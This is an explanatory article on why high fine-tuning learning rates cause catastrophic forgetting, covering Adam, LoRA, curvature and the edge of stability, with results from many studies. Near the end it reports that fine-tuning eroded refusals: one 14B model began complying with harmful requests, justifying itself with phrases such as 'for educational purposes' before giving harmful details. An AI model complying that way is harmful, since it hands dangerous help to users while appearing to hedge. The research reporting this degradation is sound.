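# Why high learning rates in fine-tuning destroy pretrained abilities, and how initialisation changes the sensitivity

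## Fine-tuning, learning rates and starting points

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data, to make it better at a narrower job. For example, engineers might fine-tune a general language model to answer chemistry questions or fill in the arguments of a software tool. The learning rate is a number that scales every change training makes to the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. If engineers set the learning rate too high, the model can lose abilities it had before, even while it learns the new job well. Researchers call a drastic loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. What counts as too high depends partly on the starting point, which includes the pretrained model and the initial weights of any new parts that engineers attach to it.

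Language models get their general abilities from pretraining. The model is trained on a very large collection of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This needs no human labels, because the correct token is already in the text. Fine-tuning starts from the saved pretrained weights, called the base checkpoint.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction task and changes the text. The data now consist of pairs, a prompt x and an example answer y, and training lowers a loss that is large when the model gives the example answer a low probability:

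L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 1/2, and 4.6 if it is 1/100. The formula has no term for the model's other abilities, so its arithmetic or French can get worse during SFT on chemistry questions without increasing the loss.

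### How a training step moves the weights

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a weight with a slope of 2 goes down by 0.02, and a weight with a slope of −0.5 goes up by 0.005. Small slopes give small steps, so a model that already fits the new data fairly well hardly moves.

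Most fine-tuning of language models uses another rule, Adam, or a close variant of it. For each weight, the algorithm that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeps two running averages: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. The update divides m by the square root of v:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · m / √v

(The full rule also corrects both averages for having started at zero, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The division cancels the size of the gradient. If a weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step, then m is 0.001, √v is also 0.001, and their ratio is 1. If the gradient is 10 at every step, the ratio is still 1. The weight moves by the learning rate in both cases, whereas gradient descent would take a step ten thousand times longer in the second. Adam's steps shrink when the gradient is inconsistent. When it keeps changing sign, positive and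 negative values cancel in m but not in v, so the ratio falls towards zero.

Kingma and Ba treat Adam's learning rate as an approximate ceiling on how far any weight moves in one step. The exception is a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step; with their default settings, its first nonzero gradient can move it by about three times the learning rate. In fine-tuning, small gradients therefore do little to protect pretrained weights. Even when a pretrained model needs only slight adjustment for the new task, Adam takes nearly full-sized steps as long as the gradients point in a consistent direction.

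Over 1,000 steps, Adam can move a weight by at most about 0.01 at a learning rate of 1e-5 (0.00001), and by at most about 1 at 1e-3. Weights in a large language model are typically a few hundredths in size, because each layer adds up thousands of products and larger weights would make the totals too large. The lower rate can therefore change a typical weight by a modest fraction of its original value, while the higher rate can change it by many times that value.

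Those limits assume that every step moves a weight in the same direction, which is rare. If the steps went up and down at random, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, reaching roughly 0.0003 at the lower learning rate and 0.03 at the higher one. Even then, the higher rate would change a weight by about as much as its original size.

The number of training steps also matters, and it depends on the batch size (the number of examples used to compute each gradient) and the number of epochs (passes through the whole training set). With 10,000 examples and two epochs, training takes 625 steps at a batch size of 32 and 2,500 at a batch size of 8. Engineers therefore need to choose the learning rate and batch size together. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fix training at two epochs and point out that small batches can suit a low learning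 rate, because the model then gets enough small steps to learn the task. Larger batches can help steady the updates when the rate is high.

The learning rate also usually changes during a run. Warm-up raises it from a low value over the first steps, and decay (also called annealing) lowers it towards the end. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) used both. Its learning rate rose linearly over the first tenth of training and fell linearly over the rest, with a peak 32 times the lowest value. When a paper gives a single learning rate for such a run, that number is normally the peak. The average under this schedule is about half the peak, so the limit of 0.01 calculated above would drop to about 0.005.

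### Measuring what fine-tuning gains and loses

Two quantities describe the outcome, and both are differences from the base checkpoint. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base checkpoint and θ′ the weights after fine-tuning. Let N be accuracy on the new task, and P the average accuracy on a set of tests of earlier abilities. Then

target gain = N(θ′) − N(θ₀)

forgetting = P(θ₀) − P(θ′)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on the new task from 40% to 65% and lowers its score on the earlier tests from 70% to 62%. Its target gain is 25 percentage points and its forgetting is 8 points. Retention is the opposite of forgetting. Forgetting can be negative, because training on one task sometimes improves performance on another.

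Joshi and colleagues use the same differences but reverse the sign of the change in earlier abilities, so a loss is negative. Their P averages scores across nine categories, including programming, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests. Averaging can hide losses, since a 45-point drop in one category lowers P by only 5 points, and the loss of an ability that none of the tests cover does not lower it at all.

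Forgetting can be measured by loss as well as by accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) defines it as the rise in loss on held-out data from the old tasks, compared with the loss at the pretrained weights. Loss can reveal damage before any answer changes from right to wrong. The total rise is also exactly the sum of the rises at each step, so a training method that limits the damage per step limits the total. But loss can also rise because the model has become less confident or picked up a different style, without losing any useful ability, so loss and accuracy may rank two fine-tuned models differently.

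### Slope, curvature and sharpness

How much harm a change in the weights does depends on the shape of the loss around the starting point as well as the size of the change. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which every position is a setting of the weights. A trained model sits near the floor of a valley, where the gradient, or slope, is close to zero, so how steeply the loss rises further out depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A short sideways step raises the loss far more in a narrow gorge than in a wide valley. The loss of a neural network usually curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in many others.

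The Hessian is the mathematical object that contains all this curvature. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. Its eigenvectors are particular directions in the landscape, and the matching eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Near the valley floor, a move of length s in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about

½ λ s²

A move of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 if the curvature is 100. Doubling the length of the move quadruples the rise. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the current weights, which in the valley picture is the curvature across the steepest walls.

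Fine-tuning updates the weights to lower the loss on the new examples. The loss on the model's earlier tasks depends on the same weights but plays no part in the updates, so a step that improves the new task can sharply raise the loss on an old one.

### Early work on forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) described a harsher version of this terrain, with "weight cliffs" where even a small move destroys earlier learning. It reviewed a decade of research that began with two papers, by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen and by Roger Ratcliff. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right, and then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old material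 when they learn new material, but much more gradually. French traced the problem to the network's use of a single set of weights for everything it has learned, which is also what makes such networks useful.

Interest in catastrophic forgetting then faded. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues noted in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) that it had received little attention since the revival of deep learning in 2006. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that a network could learn several Atari games in sequence and keep its skill at the earlier ones if training slowed changes to the weights that mattered most for those games.

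Howard and Ruder applied a related idea to language models in 2018, in a method called ULMFiT. They reasoned that the lower layers of a network hold its most general knowledge and should change least, so they gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above. On a set of film reviews, adding these layer-by-layer rates to ordinary fine-tuning of the classifier cut its error from 6.87% to 5.57%. They warned that overly aggressive fine-tuning would wipe out what the model had gained from pretraining, and that overly cautious fine-tuning would learn too slowly. Their experiments measured error on the new task, so they show whether pretrained knowledge helped the model classify text, but not whether the model kept its other abilities.

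### Three starting points

Every fine-tuning run starts from a base checkpoint, and two checkpoints of the same size and design can respond very differently to the same data. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to turn a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, into a specialist in statistics. The version with only pretraining never developed meaningful statistical reasoning, even after extensive further training, but the version that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions specialised successfully. The comparison doesn't measure which learning rates each checkpoint tolerates, but it gives some reason to doubt that one recipe will suit every checkpoint.

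Some tasks also require a new output layer. The last layer of a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but sorting reviews into positive and negative requires only one output per category. Engineers therefore attach a small layer with those outputs instead. Pretraining supplies no values for this layer, so it usually starts with random ones. In ULMFiT, only the added classifier layers were trained from scratch.

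The remaining starting point belongs to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to updating every weight. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Engineers choose r, the rank of the correction, to be much smaller than d and k. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, while W holds nearly 16.8 million. In one configuration for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced a saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

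The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues note that, with Adam and a suitably scaled initialisation, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. So two LoRA experiments with the same learning rate but different values of α may have quite different effective learning rates.

Because W stays fixed, anyone can recover the original model by removing the adapter. Zeng and Huang list this preservation of the pretrained weights as a reason why methods like LoRA reduce forgetting. The adapted model can still forget, because it computes with W and the correction together, and a large enough correction can disrupt whatever W contributes. By default the correction starts at zero, so the model starts training with exactly the same behaviour as the base checkpoint. But many pairs of A and B give a product of zero, and the optimiser updates A and B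 separately. A step of a given size in B changes the layer by an amount that depends on the current size of A, and vice versa. The starting values of A and B therefore help determine how far a given learning rate moves the model.

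## How much ability is lost at each learning rate

To measure how much ability is lost at each learning rate, researchers fine-tune copies of one checkpoint at several rates and test each model on both the new task and the old ones. In most of these experiments, lowering the rate from the highest values prevents most of the forgetting and only slightly reduces the improvement on the new task. On some new tasks, however, good improvement came only with real losses on the old ones, and in one experiment a lower rate did more damage than a higher one.

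### One model, three new tasks

Joshi and colleagues ran their main sweep on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it separately on three tasks: answering four-option chemistry questions (Science), choosing software tools and filling in their arguments (ToolUse), and answering questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a US legal exam. For each task, they tried seven learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64). They trained for two epochs and repeated each run with three random seeds.

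That gives 21 combinations per task. The usual practice is to choose the model that scores best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues compared this with a rule that maximises target gain minus forgetting. On Science, their rule led to a learning rate of 3e-5 and a batch size of 16, with a gain of 34.6 points and forgetting of 1.4 points. Choosing by the chemistry score alone added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of forgetting.

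In two runs, the model scored 67.35% on ToolUse after training at 5e-5 with a batch size of 64, and 66.32% at 1e-5 with a batch size of 16. That is a difference of one question on a 97-question test. On earlier abilities, the model lost 10.7 points at the higher rate and 1.4 at the lower, a difference of 9.27 points. These losses are averages over six tests, not the full nine categories.

Choosing by the new-task score alone can work. In the full ToolUse sweep, both rules picked the same run, with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 16, which scored 69.8% and forgot 2.8 points. But the score doesn't show when this choice goes wrong. On Science and ToolUse, the learning rates that came within 3 points of the best target gain overlapped with those that caused what Joshi and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, a drop of more than 12 points.

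The bar exam was harder to learn without forgetting. The best run, which both selection rules chose, gained 23.3 points with 9.9 points of forgetting. With forgetting limited to 3 points, the best gain from SFT was 7.3 points, less than a third as much. Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own outputs, did better here. Many of the test questions reword training questions, so the gain reflects both legal reasoning and recall. Memorising particular questions may take larger weight changes than learning an answer format, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

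The pattern also held for a model of a different size, Qwen2.5-14B. SFT on Science produced a gain of 26.5 points and 1.3 points of forgetting. SFT on the bar exam again caused more forgetting, 5.3 points for a gain of 19.9, and the score on a mathematics test fell from 76.2% to 56.6%.

Joshi and colleagues also revisited a setting where Howard Chen and colleagues had reported heavy forgetting from SFT. The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama, and the new tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the format of its answer. In each pair of rows below, the first uses the learning rate from the earlier study's released training script. Forgetting is the average drop on five other tests.

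| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Target gain (points) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 5e-5 | 128 | 9.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 1e-5 | 16 | 12.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 5e-5 | 128 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 5e-6 | 32 | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 1e-4 | 128 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 2e-5 | 16 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
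| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 1e-4 | 128 | 26.3 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 2e-5 | 16 | 24.6 | 3.9 |

On MMLU, the gentler settings produced larger gains and less forgetting. On IFEval, they reduced the gain by 1.6 to 4.4 points and the forgetting by 17 to 24 points. A good part of the forgetting that researchers had attributed to SFT itself therefore came from their settings.

### Longer runs at lower rates

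Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had reached a similar conclusion with much longer training. They chose two tasks on which open models do badly. In MedCalc, the model makes a clinical calculation, such as a stroke-risk score, from a short patient note. In ESCI, it judges whether a product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant for a shopper's search. They trained for 20 epochs at learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6 and 2e-5, and kept the checkpoint with the best score on the new task, without considering retention. Then they measured general ability, mostly as the average of IFEval, a school mathematics test and a programming test.

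The smaller rates generally gave the better combination of old and new skills. For three models trained on MedCalc, the scores at the two lower rates were:

| Model | MedCalc at 1e-6 | MedCalc at 5e-6 | General at 1e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

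On average, the higher learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. Qwen2.5-3B gained 5 points on MedCalc, which some users might consider worth the loss, while Gemma3-4B lost general ability and also got slightly worse at MedCalc.

Lin and colleagues found an exception on ESCI, where they trained some models to write out their reasoning before the label and others to give only the label. A learning rate of 1e-6 was clearly better than 5e-6 for the models that wrote out their reasoning, but 5e-6 did about as well on both measures for those that gave only the label.

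Their explanation is based on hard tokens, which are tokens in the example answers to which the model gives a low probability. The model can predict most tokens in a worked answer from what came before, but a few are hard, such as an unfamiliar conversion factor between two drugs. These produce the largest losses and change the weights the most. A bare label has very few tokens, so it has few hard ones. Lin and colleagues derive a theoretical limit on safe step size that rises as the number of hard tokens falls. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of hard tokens, because the two training sets also differed in answer length and number of examples (about 34,000 with reasoning and 49,000 without).

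A learning rate can also be too low for the model to learn the task. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of 5e-6 gave the best balance, while 5e-7 limited the mathematics score.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested even lower learning rates and found the point where training fails altogether. They taught Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of a text, using 1,024 examples and 64 training steps, and then ran four tests of unrelated abilities. The last column shows how many of the originally correct answers were still correct after fine-tuning.

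| Learning rate | Target gain (points) | Average change on the four tests | Worst change on one test | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 | 12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 3e-7 | 3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 1e-6 | 10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 3e-6 | 9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 1e-5 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

The losses grow steadily with the learning rate, but the gains show no clear trend until they collapse at 1e-5. Each row averages only two seeds, and the gain at 3e-7 has a standard error of 5 points, so the dip there probably means little. At 3e-6, the mean loss of 3 points included a loss of nearly 20 on one test.

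Even a stable score on a single test can hide losses. In a separate run with Qwen3-4B at a learning rate of 1e-6, accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

A learning rate of 1e-5 does not always cause large losses. In another of Cho and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B gained nearly 28 points on the same stance task at 1e-5 and lost an average of 4.3 on the four tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, 1e-5 was the gentle setting.

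### Which abilities suffer most

At 1e-4, the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tested, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests of code, mathematics, instruction following and responses to harmful requests, where the model has to write an answer. They fell by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. The ToolUse run at 5e-5 shows the same split. Its IFEval score dropped from 73.3% to 40.1% and its programming score from 64.0% to 47.4%, but its MMLU score fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%, and its score on a multiple-choice test of pronoun understanding rose. Lin and colleagues also saw milder losses at 5e-6 on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

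Part of the difference comes from how the tests work. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without requiring it to write anything. A written answer can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of an error that ruins the answer from 0.01% to 0.5% per token. The share of 300-token answers without such an error falls from 97% to 22%, while a choice that depends on one token hardly changes.

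The model may therefore still have knowledge that it can no longer express. The steady MMLU scores support this only indirectly, because they test different abilities from the ones that collapsed. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same skill in both formats, which would distinguish lost knowledge from lost expression. Multiple-choice scores can also fall. In the same ToolUse run, the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, fell from 47.9% to 36.1%.

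Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They didn't vary the learning rate, so their results show the damage but not how it depends on learning rate. Three of the models had been trained to estimate nutrients from meal descriptions in English. Before fine-tuning, the models recognised 98.8% of queries that had nothing to do with food; afterwards they recognised 22.6%, and one answered "Hello, world!" with a quantity of carbohydrate. When asked about a meal in another language, they replied in that language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. The trained answer format was probably overriding the models' ability to tell a greeting from a meal, which they are unlikely to have lost.

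Refusals are also among the fragile abilities. In the bar-exam run that Joshi and colleagues selected, the score on a test of responses to harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2%, although the training data were legal questions.

### Batch size and training length

Lin and colleagues saw severe losses at 5e-6, half the rate that left Joshi and colleagues' ToolUse model almost intact. Training length probably explains much of the difference. At a batch size of 16, the ToolUse run took about 500 steps (two epochs on 4,046 examples), while Lin and colleagues' MedCalc run took about 12,600 (20 epochs on 10,100 examples). Ignoring decay, Adam can move a weight by at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, which is 0.005 for the ToolUse run and 0.063 for the MedCalc run.

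But the total distance the weights could move isn't all that matters. In the Llama-3.1-8B runs on MMLU, many small steps did less harm than a few large ones. The setting that caused no forgetting had one fifth of the learning rate of the run that lost 33 points and, because of its smaller batches, eight times as many steps, so its weights could have moved 1.6 times as far. Joshi and colleagues also measured how far the weights actually moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't.

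Below the learning rate at which catastrophic losses began, a batch size of 16 caused no more forgetting than larger batches and generally matched or beat them on the new task, probably because it allowed more updates. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied from task to task. Several of the pairs described here change both learning rate and batch size, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the learning rate alone.

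On Science, Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low rate added a little gain and almost no forgetting, but didn't reach the best scores from higher rates. Three epochs may have been too few to match them. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained very small models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until all reached the same loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting but needed proportionally more steps. If large models behave similarly, moving from 3e-5 to 1e-5 would require about six epochs instead of two. Once the rate was low enough, lowering it further slowed training without reducing forgetting.

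Stopping early does not prevent the loss of ability when the learning rate is too high. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on Science and then on ToolUse at a learning rate of 5e-5, its chemistry score collapsed early in the ToolUse training.

### When the lower rate did more damage

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report a result that seems to contradict all this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems. The example answers came from a larger model and included its long chains of reasoning, with false starts and checks, up to 16,384 tokens per answer. After one epoch, the model trained at 1e-5 scored lower than the one trained at 5e-5 on all nine of their tests. Five of them show the range:

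| Test | Before fine-tuning | 5e-5, one epoch | 1e-5, one epoch | 1e-5, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 69.3% | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 54.3% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Helpful answers (TruthfulQA) | 94.4% | 79.3% | 61.6% | 63.6% |

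At the lower rate, instruction following fell by 24 points instead of 10. A second epoch restored the programming and knowledge scores but barely improved the last two.

Ren and colleagues explain this with a longer run of eight epochs (640 steps) at a learning rate of 5e-5. General abilities fell sharply and then recovered. The IFEval score dropped from 64.2% to 35.6% by step 20, was back to 58.2% by step 80, and ended at 68.4%. Meanwhile, the average MATH500 answer grew from 1,100 tokens to 22,700 by step 20, then shrank to 5,300. The model seems to have learned to imitate the look of long reasoning before it learned to reason that way, and for a while it gave rambling answers to every kind of question. If so, a short run at a low rate ends before general abilities have recovered.

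The scores fit that reading fairly well. After two epochs at 1e-5, the model scored close to the longer run at step 40 on mathematics (88.9% against 88.1%), programming (38.2% against 38.6%) and broad knowledge (69.4% against 69.5%). Step 40 came during warm-up, when the rate was still climbing towards 5e-5. The learning rates of all steps up to that point add up to roughly 0.0006, compared with 0.0008 for the two epochs at 1e-5, so the weights had probably moved a similar distance in both runs. The scores match less closely on instruction following (41.6% against 45.4%) and poorly on TruthfulQA (63.6% against 77.9%).

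The worst point came at step 20, when warm-up had raised the learning rate to only about 1.6e-5, so small steps did not prevent the dip.

The conflict with the earlier sweeps is smaller than it looks, because Joshi and colleagues compared runs that had learned the new task about equally well, whereas Ren and colleagues' run at 1e-5 had learned less mathematics and lost more of everything else. The rule that lower rates are safer holds up reasonably well for choosing between runs that have both learned the task, but not for a fixed, short training budget, at least when the example answers are long and unlike anything the model would write itself. In that case, an engineer who lowers the rate also needs to train for longer, and should test earlier abilities at several points in the run, because a single early test can't distinguish a temporary dip from a lasting loss.

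Recovery was weaker in smaller models, and Qwen3-1.7B ended with marginal gains or losses on every test. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality produced little or no recovery, even in the larger models. High learning rates could still cause losses, as Ren and colleagues found when they trained the 14B model for 16 epochs under several schedules. At 5e-5 with decay, performance held steady or kept improving on most tests. At 5e-5 without decay, some abilities outside mathematics began to decline late in training. At 1e-4 without decay, scores dropped broadly, including in mathematics.

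Safety did not recover. After training on the long reasoning, all three main models complied with harmful requests substantially more often. The 14B model often began with a warning, justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. A keyword-based detector found such justifications in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning. After training on only the final solutions from the same answers, the figure was 31.0%, and the loss of safety was much smaller.

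## Curvature and the largest step a model tolerates

The curvature of the fine-tuning loss limits how large a step can be before training becomes unstable, while the curvature of the pretraining loss determines how much a given change in the weights degrades earlier abilities. These curvatures can differ widely, so a learning rate can keep training on the new task stable and still do heavy damage to pretrained abilities.

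### The stability limit

Take a loss with one weight and constant curvature, L(x) = ½λx². Its minimum is at zero, so x is also the error, the distance still to go. The slope at x is λx, and a step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1. It grows if the factor is below −1, which happens when η is larger than 2/λ. With λ = 100, the limit is 0.02:

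| Learning rate | Factor per step | Size of error after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.020 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

At a learning rate of 0.019, each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, a little closer than before. At 0.021, each step lands a little further away, and after 20 steps the distance from the minimum has grown 6.7-fold and the loss 45-fold.

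With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, the limit is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.11, the error along the steep direction grows by a fifth at every step, while the error along the shallow one shrinks.

### What real networks do past the limit

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move, so crossing the limit need not ruin a run. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. In one run at a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights then began to swing back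 and forth along the steepest direction, further each time. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the loss would have kept growing, but in the network it came back down and continued to fall unevenly while sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

The learning rate therefore helps determine how sharp a region training ends up in. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, sharpness immediately started rising and stopped at the new limit. This is one reason a model's pretraining affects how much it later forgets. A low enough rate keeps sharpness below the limit throughout, but training is slow. One such run took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger rate.

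Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied runs that start above the limit. They began with a network simple enough to solve, with one hidden layer of n units, no nonlinearity and a single training example whose target is zero. Let f be the network's output, which is also its error, and let λ be its curvature (strictly, a close relative of sharpness called the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel). Each step then gives exactly

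fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + ηfₜ² · η/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

The first equation is the rule for the quadratic plus a term that is tiny while the error is small. The second changes the curvature by an amount that grows with the square of the error. If the learning rate is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting curvature, the error shrinks and the curvature hardly changes. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the error grows at first, but ηλ − 4 is negative, so the growing error lowers the curvature until the learning rate is below 2/λ. Above 4/λ₀, error and curvature both grow and training fails.

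Suppose a network 1,000 units wide starts with a curvature of 100 and an error of 1, and trains at a learning rate of 0.03. The error roughly doubles at every step at first, and reaches about 890 by step 11. By then the curvature has dropped to 63, just under the limit of 67 for this learning rate. One step later the curvature is about 12, and the error then shrinks toward zero, leaving a curvature of about 8. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because training is thrown from a sharp region into a flatter one.

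They found the same three regimes in realistic networks trained with squared error. For networks with ReLU activations, the catapult range extended to about 12/λ₀, and rates in that range often gave the best test accuracy. But these networks started from random weights, so they had no learned abilities to lose by leaving the starting region. A pretrained model's abilities depend on the region where fine-tuning starts. A catapult during fine-tuning would move the model to a region where the fine-tuning loss is flatter, but nothing in the process would keep the pretraining loss low there.

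### The limit for Adam

Adam changes the limit in two ways. First, it replaces the current gradient with m, a running average of recent gradients. At the limit, a weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other at every step, so its gradient keeps changing sign. With the usual setting, β₁ = 0.9, each new gradient contributes a tenth of the average, and the average of an alternating gradient is 1/19 of the gradient's size. The limit therefore rises 19-fold, from 2/λ to 38/λ.

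The second change comes from dividing by √v, the typical size of recent gradients. For a single weight, the limit becomes

η = 38√v/λ

With λ = 100 and √v = 0.001, the limit is 3.8e-4. If the gradients shrink until √v is 0.00001, the limit falls to 3.8e-6. Gradient descent's limit depends only on curvature, so smaller gradients alone don't lower it. In practice, noise from small batches adds to v and helps keep the limit from falling so far.

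With many weights, the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling of each weight. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that in full-batch training it typically settles at 38/η, while ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising. When the weights start to oscillate in a sharp region, the gradients grow, v grows with them, and the steps get smaller, so Adam can continue into regions that gradient descent would be forced to leave. This adjustment isn't always smooth. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces sudden jumps in the loss to preconditioned sharpness exceeding Adam's limit.

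All these limits assume that the loss is roughly quadratic over the length of a step. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, measured the loss along Adam's update direction in six small models, shortly before such jumps. The loss was quadratic only in a narrow core around the minimum and rose much more steeply outside it. In a small transformer trained on modular division, a typical update was by then about as long as the core was wide. When the loss has this shape, a safe step size estimated from the curvature at the minimum would be too large.

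### What is not known for language models

Nobody has established that language models train at the edge of stability. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) gives three reasons for doubt: language models train on small random batches, typically see each text only once, and use optimisers that already adjust for sharpness. Sharpness also takes too much computation to measure exactly in a large model.

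Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, used a substitute that needs less computation. They take the direction of the optimiser's next step, find the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss, and divide 2 by that rate. The search usually needs only five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, this measure fell early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of it as the learning rate decreased. The rise is consistent with the edge of stability, but doesn't show that the limit constrained sharpness. They found more direct evidence in a GPT-style model, where they could also compute the preconditioned sharpness. This sharpness stayed at Adam's limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate fell.

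On a one-weight quadratic, steps stop lowering the loss at the learning rate where each step exactly reverses the one before. But in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when language models were trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, steps could leave the loss unchanged on average without coming close to reversing each other.

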